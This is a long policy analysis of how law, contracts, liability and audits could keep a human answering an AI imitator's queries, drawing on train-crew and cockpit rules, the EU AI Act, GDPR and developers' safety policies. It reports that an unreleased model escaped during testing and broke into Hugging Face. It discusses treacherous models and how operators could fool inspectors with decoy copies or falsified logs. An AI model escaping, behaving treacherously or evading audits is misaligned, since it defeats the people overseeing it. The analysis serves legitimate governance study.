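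The FRA took up the question in 2013, after an oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. It proposed a two-person rule in 2016 but withdrew it in 2019 because its accident data didn't show that one-person crews were less safe. Another court struck down the withdrawal in 2021, and the agency started again.

By 2024 the agency still had no statistics showing that a second person prevents accidents. It pointed out that some trains were now nearly three miles long, and that the rate of accidents caused by human error had risen by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022. A new automatic braking system did not perform eight of the conductor's safety tasks. The agency also relied on testimony, including a former engineer's account of sounding the horn and bell at a small child on the track, without effect. The conductor ran out onto the nose of the engine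 and got the child's attention in time.

In dissent, Judge Elizabeth Branch objected that the FRA was relying on largely the same research it had found inadequate in 2019, and that it had never connected longer trains or human error to crew size. Even at Lac-Mégantic, Canadian investigators couldn't conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to the accident. The majority replied that major rail accidents are rare and catastrophic, so an agency that required statistical certainty couldn't act until crashes had happened.

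Branch accurately describes the evidence, which is thin. But the evidence on the other side is nearly as thin, since the railroads couldn't show that crew size makes no difference.

### The wages nobody counted

The railroads' economic argument was that the FRA had left out the rule's largest cost, the wages they could otherwise save by switching to one-person crews. The agency's estimate of $6.6 million over ten years covered costs such as equipment and paperwork. The railroads put the lost savings at $264.7 million over the first ten years of a gradual switch, according to FreightWaves' *Railroads want feds to scrap 2-person train crew rule*. That is 40 times the agency's estimate, although the figure comes from a consultant's 2016 analysis.

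The majority answered that the rail safety statute doesn't tell the agency to regulate where "appropriate", a word that the Supreme Court had read in an air pollution case as requiring some attention to cost. It added that the cost estimates the railroads cited in court were for the 2016 proposal, which was stricter about hazardous cargo, and that a railroad can avoid paying a second person by showing that one is as safe as two.

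Branch pointed out that the FRA had counted such wages in 2016, and that a railroad must keep paying the second person while it waits for approval. The agency had also told the judges that it expected two people to remain the general rule. Her argument is stronger, because a cost that most large railroads will probably keep paying is hardly hypothetical.

The rule might still be justified if that cost were counted. The railroads put it at about $26 million a year. If a life is worth $13 million, roughly the value US transport officials use, then the 47 deaths at Lac-Mégantic cost about $611 million. On those numbers, the second person is worth the money if they prevent one such disaster every 23 years, but nobody has the data to say whether they do.

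### The way out

The rule lets small and medium-sized railroads run trains without the second person in some cases. They may keep one-person operations that were at least two years old when the rule took effect, and may start new ones that don't carry hazardous cargo. They must notify the FRA, adopt certain safety procedures and fit an alerter, a device that stops the train if the engineer no longer responds.

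The largest railroads need the agency's approval to run trains with one person, as does any railroad that wants to start carrying hazardous cargo that way. They have to submit a detailed risk assessment, which the public can comment on for 60 days, and show that the operation would be "as safe or safer" with one person than with two. If the agency approves, they must report safety data every year.

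First Coast Railroad applied on 8 May 2025. The FRA published the request on 14 April 2026, in its *Petitions for Special Approval of One-Person Train Crew Operations* (2026), and said the railroad couldn't begin until it had approval. Under the rule, the agency normally decides within 120 days of receiving a petition, but it took 341 days to publish this one.

First Coast proposes to rely on an alerter and keep a conductor near the train instead of aboard. In *FRA Should Reject First Coast Railroad's Petition for One Person Train Crew* (2026), the Transportation Trades Department, a federation of unions, objects that an alerter can't give first aid or brief an ambulance crew. It also asks what the railroad would gain if the conductor has to stay nearby anyway. One possible gain is that a conductor on the ground could serve several trains, much as one remote agent serves many robotaxis.

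In 2025 the railroads' trade association asked the Trump administration to repeal the rule and called its approval process "illusory". Although the FRA had 57 deregulatory efforts under way that June, according to Progressive Railroading's *Deregulation, streamlining NEPA, grant reform among FRA's priorities, deputy administrator says* (2025), the administration defended the rule in court. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen, the engineers' union, thanked it for doing so.

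The judges left the rule in place because they decided that the FRA was allowed to require two people. They did not decide that it had to, so a later administration could drop the requirement through the same procedure if it gave adequate reasons.

### Who has to prove it

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet, and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone, so that long flights need fewer pilots. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed this plan for EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. They concluded that nobody could currently show that it would be as safe as having both pilots at work. Their report doesn't cover flights with only one pilot aboard, which a companion study examined.

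A pilot who has just woken up may think poorly for up to 35 minutes, but in an emergency the pilot flying alone needs help at once. In simulator tests, many pilots had trouble waiting out a fixed recovery period before returning to work. The pilot flying alone may also need the toilet before the other is fit to take over.

A lone pilot also has no colleague to notice incapacitation or mistakes. In one simulation, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to detect that a colleague was incapacitated, and Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could do it as reliably. One test pilot, flying alone, chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake stood until the resting pilot came back and they went through the decision together.

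The manufacturers hadn't given Rutten and colleagues details of the cockpit systems meant to solve some of these problems. Without those details, the researchers couldn't estimate how well the systems would work, so they couldn't conclude that the plan was equally safe. If the regulator had needed to prove that one pilot was more dangerous, the lack of information would have helped the manufacturers. Placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the human gives that party a reason to disclose what it knows.

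The burden of proof matters most for rare disasters, where neither side can prove much and whoever has to supply the proof will usually lose, at least for years. Suppose that trains with two-person crews have one serious accident in a million trips, and a railroad must show with 95% confidence that a one-person crew is at most twice as dangerous. By the rule of 3/n, 1.5 million trips with no serious accidents would be enough. But a one-person crew exactly as safe as a two-person crew would average 1.5 serious accidents over that many trips, and would have only a 22% chance of having none. Opponents would find it just as hard to prove that a one-person crew was more dangerous.

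The FRA's reversal is an example of this. In 2019 it treated the lack of data as a reason not to require a second person, but in 2024, with little new data, it required a large railroad to supply the evidence before removing one. The equivalent for an imitator would be a rule that the demonstrator stays until the operator shows that her absence adds no risk.

That standard could also keep people in jobs where they are no longer useful, because "as safe or safer" rules out even a tiny increase in risk in return for a large saving. The FRA softens it by accepting a reasoned risk assessment instead of millions of accident-free trips. EASA instead wants manufacturers to develop new cockpit technology in ordinary two-pilot flights first, and will consider smaller crews only if the data from those flights show a safety benefit. An operator could test an AI stand-in the same way, by comparing its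 answers with the demonstrator's while she still makes the decisions.

### Article 14 and the stop button

The EU's AI Act (2024) takes a different approach from the rules for trains and planes by requiring developers, in Article 14, to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, reject its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

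High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and parts of policing. Restaurant bookings and ordinary refunds aren't on the list, so the travel agency and the refund clerk's employer could ignore Article 14.

Suppose, though, that a bank uses an imitator of its best loan officer and raises α until the imitator never asks anything. The bank could probably still satisfy Article 14 by having a trained employee watch the decisions and giving that employee a way to stop them, because the article requires that a person be able to intervene but doesn't require the system to ask for intervention. The decisions would all look confident, and nothing would show the employee which ones the models had disagreed on.

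The provision on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, is much more specific. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to police and border work where the law considers the requirement disproportionate.

The Act originally required these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

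### A right to reach a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the result.

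Asking questions does little to help an imitator comply with this rule. If the bank's imitator passes 4% of loan applications to the loan officer, the other 96% of applicants still receive an automated decision. The person who reviews a complaint doesn't have to be the loan officer and gets involved only after the decision. A review at that point can correct a wrongly refused loan, but it would not help with an irreversible disaster.

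Courts have read Article 22 fairly strictly. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in closing some drivers' accounts.

Legislators have been moving toward allowing more automated decisions. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people, as long as those people can learn about the decisions, contest them and obtain human intervention. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making clear that a firm may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

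California went further than any of these for one kind of decision. Since January 2025, a state law has barred health insurers from relying on an AI system alone to refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary. A licensed doctor or other qualified health professional must make that decision.

| | Who must be there | When a person must decide | Required outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US train crew rule | Two people aboard | Not specified | Equal safety, to remove one |
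| EU pilot rule | Two pilots | Not specified | Equal safety, before EASA would change it |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Someone able to oversee and stop the system | Not specified, except for biometric matches | None that anyone measures |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone who can intervene | In every significant decision, unless an exception applies | None |
| California health insurance law | A qualified health professional | Before every refusal on medical grounds | None |

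The GDPR and the California law require a person for a whole class of decisions, including easy cases. This eliminates most of the savings an imitator offers and gives firms a strong reason to make each human decision as quick as possible. None of the rules above sets a query rate or requires a machine to ask when it is uncertain.

### A doctor for 1.2 seconds

ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the account. At the $60 an hour used in earlier examples, 1.2 seconds of a person's time costs two cents, compared with $2 for a two-minute answer. If a law requires a human to make each decision but not to think about it, competition will favour firms that spend only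 two cents on each one.

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, made the general case against such laws in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and found that most rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong, which people do badly. They tend either to defer to the machine or to overrule it in the wrong cases. Green also argued that the policies make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by saying that a human has the last word, and then blame that human when something goes wrong.

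Later evidence mostly supports the first objection. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and the remote agent who wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus wasn't loading children had full authority to give the right answer.

The law can require more than a signature. The Amsterdam court examined what Uber's staff had done, and the UK's new law makes "meaningful" human involvement the test. Such standards can catch the worst cases, but these usually reach a court only after the harm, and only if somebody sues.

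A better reply, in the imitator's case, is that Green's evidence concerns people who check a machine's proposals. A conductor does work of their own, such as setting a hand brake, and a demonstrator chooses the action herself, so both are useful even if they check nothing. But the demonstrator's job can easily turn into checking. If the screen shows her the imitator's top-ranked action with a button marked "confirm", she is reviewing a machine's proposal, as Anthropic's testers were.

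Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public gets a say. He doesn't conclude that governments should simply drop the human. Like the rules for trains and cockpits, his proposal puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to automate.

### Work that moves, and rules that stay

Railroads can't move their tracks to another country, but freight can move to trucks. According to a study that the railroads' trade association submitted to the FRA in 2022, automation could give trucks an advantage in labour costs. California long barred driverless heavy trucks while Texas allowed them, and Aurora started its driverless freight service in Texas. A two-person crew rule could make transport as a whole more dangerous if it shifted enough freight to trucks and those trucks had more accidents per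 tonne than trains.

A travel agency can move its software abroad much more easily than a trucking company can move a route. A rule that applied only to firms based in one country would mostly penalise those firms. The AI Act avoids some of this by also covering foreign companies whose systems produce results for use in the EU, so a company can't escape the law just by moving its office. But it can still offer its cheaper, unsupervised system outside the EU. If countries are racing to build powerful AI, and the winner may affect everyone, a law that binds only one side leaves much of the problem unsolved.

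The opposite danger is a law that is hard to repeal once it is no longer needed. State full-crew laws kept firemen on some trains long after diesel engines had replaced steam. Similarly, the travel agency's demonstrator might have almost nothing left to do late in a run, but a law requiring round-the-clock cover would make the agency keep paying for it until the law was repealed.

Legislators could give the rule an expiry date, but then the burden of proof would return to the people who want to keep the human. An approval process like the FRA's keeps that burden on the operator, as long as the agency responds to applications. If an application can wait 341 days for its first public notice, the railroads' complaint that the exit from the rule is illusory looks more reasonable.

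### What a rule for an imitator would have to say

A legal minimum on how often the imitator asks its human would work poorly, because a firm could meet it with trivial questions. If the minimum were 1% of decisions, the firm could ask whether restaurants look good on Instagram and let the imitator handle large payments alone. A fixed minimum would also require needless questions from an imitator that had really learned its job, and too few during a crisis unlike anything in its data.

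It would make more sense to regulate what triggers a query. The rule would have to cover the list of models and their prior weights as well as α, because a firm could stop the imitator from asking without changing α. In the refund example, where α was 0.1, a firm could cut Model B's prior weight from 30% to 5%. Model B would then never enter the top set, and the imitator would never ask.

Each of the other provisions would close a similar gap.

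| What the rule would fix | What a firm could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| α, the list of models and their prior weights | Leave α alone and remove the models that disagree |
| Who may answer | Use an AI stand-in, or a stranger who would choose differently |
| What the demonstrator sees, and how long she has | Show her the imitator's choice and allow her one second |
| What the imitator does while it waits | Let it act when nobody answers |
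| How many people are available when queries surge | Staff for a quiet day, then loosen the threshold in an emergency |
| What evidence permits removal | Point to a clean record |

The waiting rule would have to vary by task. A refund can wait until morning, but a vehicle on a motorway needs somewhere to stop while it waits. The rule would also need to allow for a change of demonstrator, since people retire. A successor could answer queries alongside the original demonstrator for a while, so that the imitator learned the successor's choices before the original demonstrator left.

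Legislators could limit the expense by applying these requirements only where a mistake could cause serious, irreversible harm. This would exempt the travel agency and most refund systems. A firm that handled both kinds of decision could keep its demonstrator only for the dangerous ones.

The hardest number to set by law is α, because a safe value depends on the correct model's prior weight, which no regulator knows. A regulator could instead approve a low α at the start and require a new application before the operator raises it. That would stop an operator from quietly raising α after years of routine questions, but it couldn't guarantee that the first value was low enough. The regulator would also need some way to check, from outside the firm, which value the imitator was really using.

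## Could promises, contracts, liability or audits keep the human in place?

Even where no law requires a firm to keep its human demonstrator, the firm can promise to, and workers, courts, insurers or rivals can give it a reason to keep her. But outsiders can't see α the way they can count the crew on a train. Any arrangement to keep her therefore needs a way to detect when the firm has stopped asking, and must leave the firm worse off if it has.

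### A promise that gets harder to keep

A travel agency might promise its clients that the imitator will always be able to ask its expert. At first the imitator asks often, and the expert is clearly worth her pay. A few years later, the clients have signed and the imitator asks only once a day, but keeping an expert available around the clock still costs $525,600 a year. The agency now gains by breaking a promise it meant when it made it. Economists call this time inconsistency.

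Breaking the promise would also be hard to detect, because clients expect the imitator to ask fewer questions over time anyway. The demonstrator would notice the drop, but even she couldn't tell whether the imitator had learned more or somebody had raised α.

### Two agencies, four outcomes

Suppose agencies A and B each make $3 million a year while both keep a demonstrator. An agency that drops its demonstrator saves $0.5 million and takes $1 million of profit from a rival that keeps its own. It also makes mistakes that put customers off automated booking in general, which costs each agency $0.8 million. The table gives A's profit first, then B's, in millions of dollars.

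| | B keeps the human | B drops the human |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the human** | 3.0, 3.0 | 1.2, 3.7 |
| **A drops the human** | 3.7, 1.2 | 1.9, 1.9 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns $0.7 million more by dropping its human demonstrator, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop theirs, and each ends up $1.1 million worse off than if both had kept theirs.

A penalty of more than $0.7 million for dropping the human would remove the temptation if the firm always had to pay it. If an inspector caught only one offender in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $7 million, which is more than two years' profit.

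Each agency could also promise to keep its demonstrator as long as the other does. If each can see what the other does, neither can gain for long by dropping its demonstrator alone, so the choice is between both keeping them and earning $3.0 million each, or both dropping them and earning $1.9 million each. The offer is also safe to make, because if B refuses, A drops its demonstrator and earns the $1.9 million it would have earned anyway.

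The deal becomes fragile when cheating takes time to discover. An agency that cheats earns $0.7 million a year more than under the deal until the other agency finds out and responds, and $1.1 million a year less after that. Over ten years, cheating pays if it stays hidden for more than about six. A manager who looks only two years ahead would cheat if the cheating could stay hidden for 15 months.

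The deal also depends on the agencies bearing the losses from mistakes. If strangers bore the $0.8 million losses instead, each agency would make $3.5 million when both dropped the human, and neither would want a deal to keep her. Competition authorities might ask why two rivals had agreed to keep an expense that both could avoid.

### What AI developers promised

Leading AI developers' safety policies promise safeguards that take money and time, but a demonstrator on call isn't one of them. Developers have changed some of these promises because of competition.

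Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and stopped promising to meet such a standard regardless of what its rivals did. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the unconditional promise because it expected the problem, not because a rival had already forced the choice.

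The policy now contains three promises that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| What Anthropic would need to know | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or has lost its lead |
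| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of the three promises requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so a promise that depends on the situation has little force.

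Anthropic had revised smaller commitments earlier. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied its next security standard to a model, it excluded more kinds of insiders from the threats that standard had to stop. It argued that the relevant dangers didn't depend much on insiders stealing the model. Some later changes tightened the policy. In April 2026, for example, it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, demand outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

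Anthropic's board can change the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the trust, and the company can publish the new version on the day it takes effect. The people involved also change. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the 2026 rewrite, wasn't at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. An imitator might run for decades, so its operator's promise would have to survive many such changes.

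Under an exception in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

The public acknowledgement is valuable because an operator couldn't quietly raise α under such a rule. The other conditions are weaker. Once a careless rival has made the world more dangerous, relaxing one more safeguard may add little to the total danger. And an operator could cut its imitator's queries by 99% and still be more protective than a rival with no safeguards.

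Google DeepMind similarly said in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

But developers sometimes accept a disadvantage that their rivals don't share. In August 2026, OpenAI made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, after an unreleased model that it had not been monitoring escaped during testing and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. In September, after another escape, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

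This is good evidence that companies will sometimes accept extra costs despite competition. However, OpenAI acted after incidents, and an imitator's demonstrator is there to prevent the first one. An extra 20% is also small compared with the cost of a human. At the earlier figures of $0.001 per machine decision and $2 per query, it would pay for one query in every 10,000 decisions.

### Pledges made together

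OpenAI has also looked for a deal with its rivals. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other developers (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin notes that they didn't say who would check or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. The deal in the two-agency example depends on both of these.

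The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, is a broader joint pledge. Its signatories promise a common framework for testing advanced models. Developers promise to be able to shut their models down and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains no deadlines, common risk limits or penalties, so a developer could delay independent testing for years without clearly breaking the pledge.

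The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories of the declaration, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The Dutch list may have more countries because the declaration remains open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when Stanciuc wrote. The list would therefore give little reassurance to a developer that would keep a costly safeguard only if all its main rivals did the same.

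The plan to share information about serious incidents, including failures to control AI, may be the most useful part for a future deal, because developers could then learn sooner that a rival had become careless. But an imitator whose operator has raised α may go years without an incident to report.

### A contract with the workers

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have a contract that keeps people working alongside machines. The International Longshoremen's Association and the port employers agreed to it after a three-day strike in October 2024, and it runs for six years, until 30 September 2030. It continues an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery that works without any human interaction.

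This contract has an advantage over a public promise, because the people who benefit are there every day and can see whether the employer keeps it. A crane with no operator is much easier to notice than a changed α. Dockworkers can also close a port, which makes a breach expensive.

A lone demonstrator usually has much less power, but her contract could still protect her position if the firm owed her several years' pay on dismissal. If it owed her five years' pay, dismissing her would save no money for five years, though it would avoid the delays caused by asking her questions. The payment has to be large to deter dismissal. When railroads removed firemen in the 1960s, they paid only about $2,000 in severance per job.

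Labour contracts protect jobs, though, while the guarantee depends on the imitator asking the demonstrator questions. A firm could keep paying her and raise α until the imitator never asked her anything. Contracts can also end or lose their force, as the firemen's 1937 agreement did in the 1960s. The dockworkers will have to bargain for their ban again by 2030, when automatic cranes may be cheaper and better.

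### Making the firm pay for the damage

Liability law can give a firm a financial reason to keep the demonstrator without requiring it to. Suppose dropping her saves $525,600 a year but adds one in 1,000 to the annual chance of an accident that does $1 billion of damage. That adds $1 million a year in expected damage, so a firm that had to pay for all the damage would keep her.

A firm can't pay more than it owns, however. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). With an extra accident risk of Δp, damage of D and assets of W, the firm keeps the human only if

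Δp × (the smaller of D and W) > her cost

In this example, liability gives the firm enough reason to keep the demonstrator only if it has at least $525.6 million in assets. Compulsory insurance can help keep her in place at a smaller firm, if the insurer knows whether she is still there.

| | Yearly cost to the firm of the added risk | Does it keep her? |
|---|---|---|
| Firm with $2 billion in assets | $1 million | Yes |
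| Firm with $200 million in assets | $200,000 | No |
| The smaller firm, fully insured, and the insurer checks | $1 million in extra premium | Yes |
| The smaller firm, fully insured, and the insurer doesn't check | Nothing | No |

The insurer also has to know the size of the risk. By the rule of 3/n, it would need 3,000 firm-years without an accident to be 95% confident that the annual risk was below one in 1,000. With 50 insured firms, that takes 60 years. If the insurer can only narrow the added risk to between one in 100,000 and one in 100, a fair extra premium could be anything from $10,000 to $10 million. The firm would keep the human at the high end of that range but drop her at the low end.

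Insurers spread uncertain risks across many customers, which works badly if many imitators share a fault and fail together. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several insurers, including WR Berkley, had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become much worse. Suppose dropping the demonstrator also adds five percentage points to the annual chance of such a near miss. An extra $20 million in damages for each near miss would cost the firm $1 million a year on average, as much as full liability for the disaster. Even the smaller firm could pay that, so it would keep her.

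Weil's proposal works only if near misses happen. There are none if a treacherous model behaves perfectly until its one disastrous error. If that error kills everyone, no court can award damages afterward.

### What an inspector could check

The imitator is, in principle, unusually easy to audit, because Cohen and colleagues make it record at every step whether it or the demonstrator chose the action. An inspector with this log, the list of models, their prior weights and α can recalculate the query probability, θ_q, that the imitator should have had at each step.

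Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of queries. If the total is 1,000, the actual number would normally vary by about 30 either way by chance. An operator who secretly skipped a fifth of the queries would log about 800, far too few to be explained by chance. But one who skipped only 3% would probably escape notice, and could choose the 30 questions that were most expensive to ask.

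The check gets weaker as questions become rarer. At one question a day, chance can move the yearly total by up to 19, so an operator could skip a question every three weeks without arousing suspicion. The inspector could solve this by supplying the imitator's random numbers in advance. The log would then have to show a question at every step where the calculation required one, and a single missing question would expose the operator.

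All this assumes that the operator has not falsified the log and that it comes from the system that serves the clients. An operator has several ways to deceive an inspector.

| What the inspector checks | How an operator could disguise it | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| The value of α | Show the inspector one copy and run another | Give both copies the same cases and compare |
| The query log | Invent routine questions and delete awkward ones | Send a copy of each entry to the inspector at once |
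| Response times | Make an AI stand-in wait two minutes before it answers | Visit without notice |
| Whether a person answered | Have her confirm the stand-in's answers | Interview her and watch her work |

Researchers have tested a way to check whether a firm is running the system it claims to run. In *Model Equality Testing* (2025), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared the outputs of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama language models with the outputs of Meta's published versions, and found a difference in 11 of them. An inspector could compare an imitator with its approved copy in the same way, without the operator's cooperation.

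Such a comparison works best for differences that affect ordinary cases. Two copies with different values of α may behave identically on 10,000 routine bookings and differ only when an airline goes on strike. The inspector would have to choose unusual cases to test, and couldn't be sure of including one where the copies differ.

Some inspectors already work inside AI companies. In November 2026 OpenAI described a pilot in which four outside organisations assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the rules cover secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, settling disputes and publishing the results. An inspector examining α would need much the same access. Confidential inspection might also suit the robotaxi companies that refused to publish how often their cars ask for help.

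Anthropic's rules also provide for outside review by organisations that have no financial interest in the company and can publish what they like, except for confidential information. But Anthropic has to commission this review only in certain cases, such as when it removes important information from the public report on a highly capable model. About once a year, it also commissions a compliance check, which covers whether it followed its procedures but not whether they worked. An imitator's operator could raise α to a dangerous level and still pass that kind of check by carefully documenting the decision.

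Employees can report some of what happens between inspections, since whoever changes α knows about it and several colleagues may too. Anthropic shares its full risk reports with at least 200 of its staff and lets them report violations anonymously. But staff who are paid partly in shares have a reason to keep quiet about a change that raises profits.

### What each arrangement needs

The arrangements below run from the fewest requirements to the most.

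| Arrangement | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|
| Public promise | A firm that stays willing when the promise becomes expensive |
| Labour contract | Workers who can make a breach costly, and a new agreement when the old one ends |
| Liability | Damage that a court can trace to the firm and the firm can afford |
| Insurance | A risk the insurer can estimate, and a way to check that the human is still answering |
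| Audit with a penalty | Access to the running system, and somebody independent with the power to punish |
| Conditional promise between rivals | An audit of every serious rival, and damage that the rivals themselves would feel |

Liability should be enough for mistakes that are common and affordable, such as wrong refunds, because the firm soon learns what they cost. Liability and insurance are least reliable for the rare disasters that the imitator's guarantee is about. Audits are more promising there, because an inspector can find a raised α before anything goes wrong. In the example of the two agencies, cheating was profitable over a decade because it could go on for six years. Inspections every three months would limit it to three months. A firm could then risk promising to keep its human as long as its rivals keep theirs.
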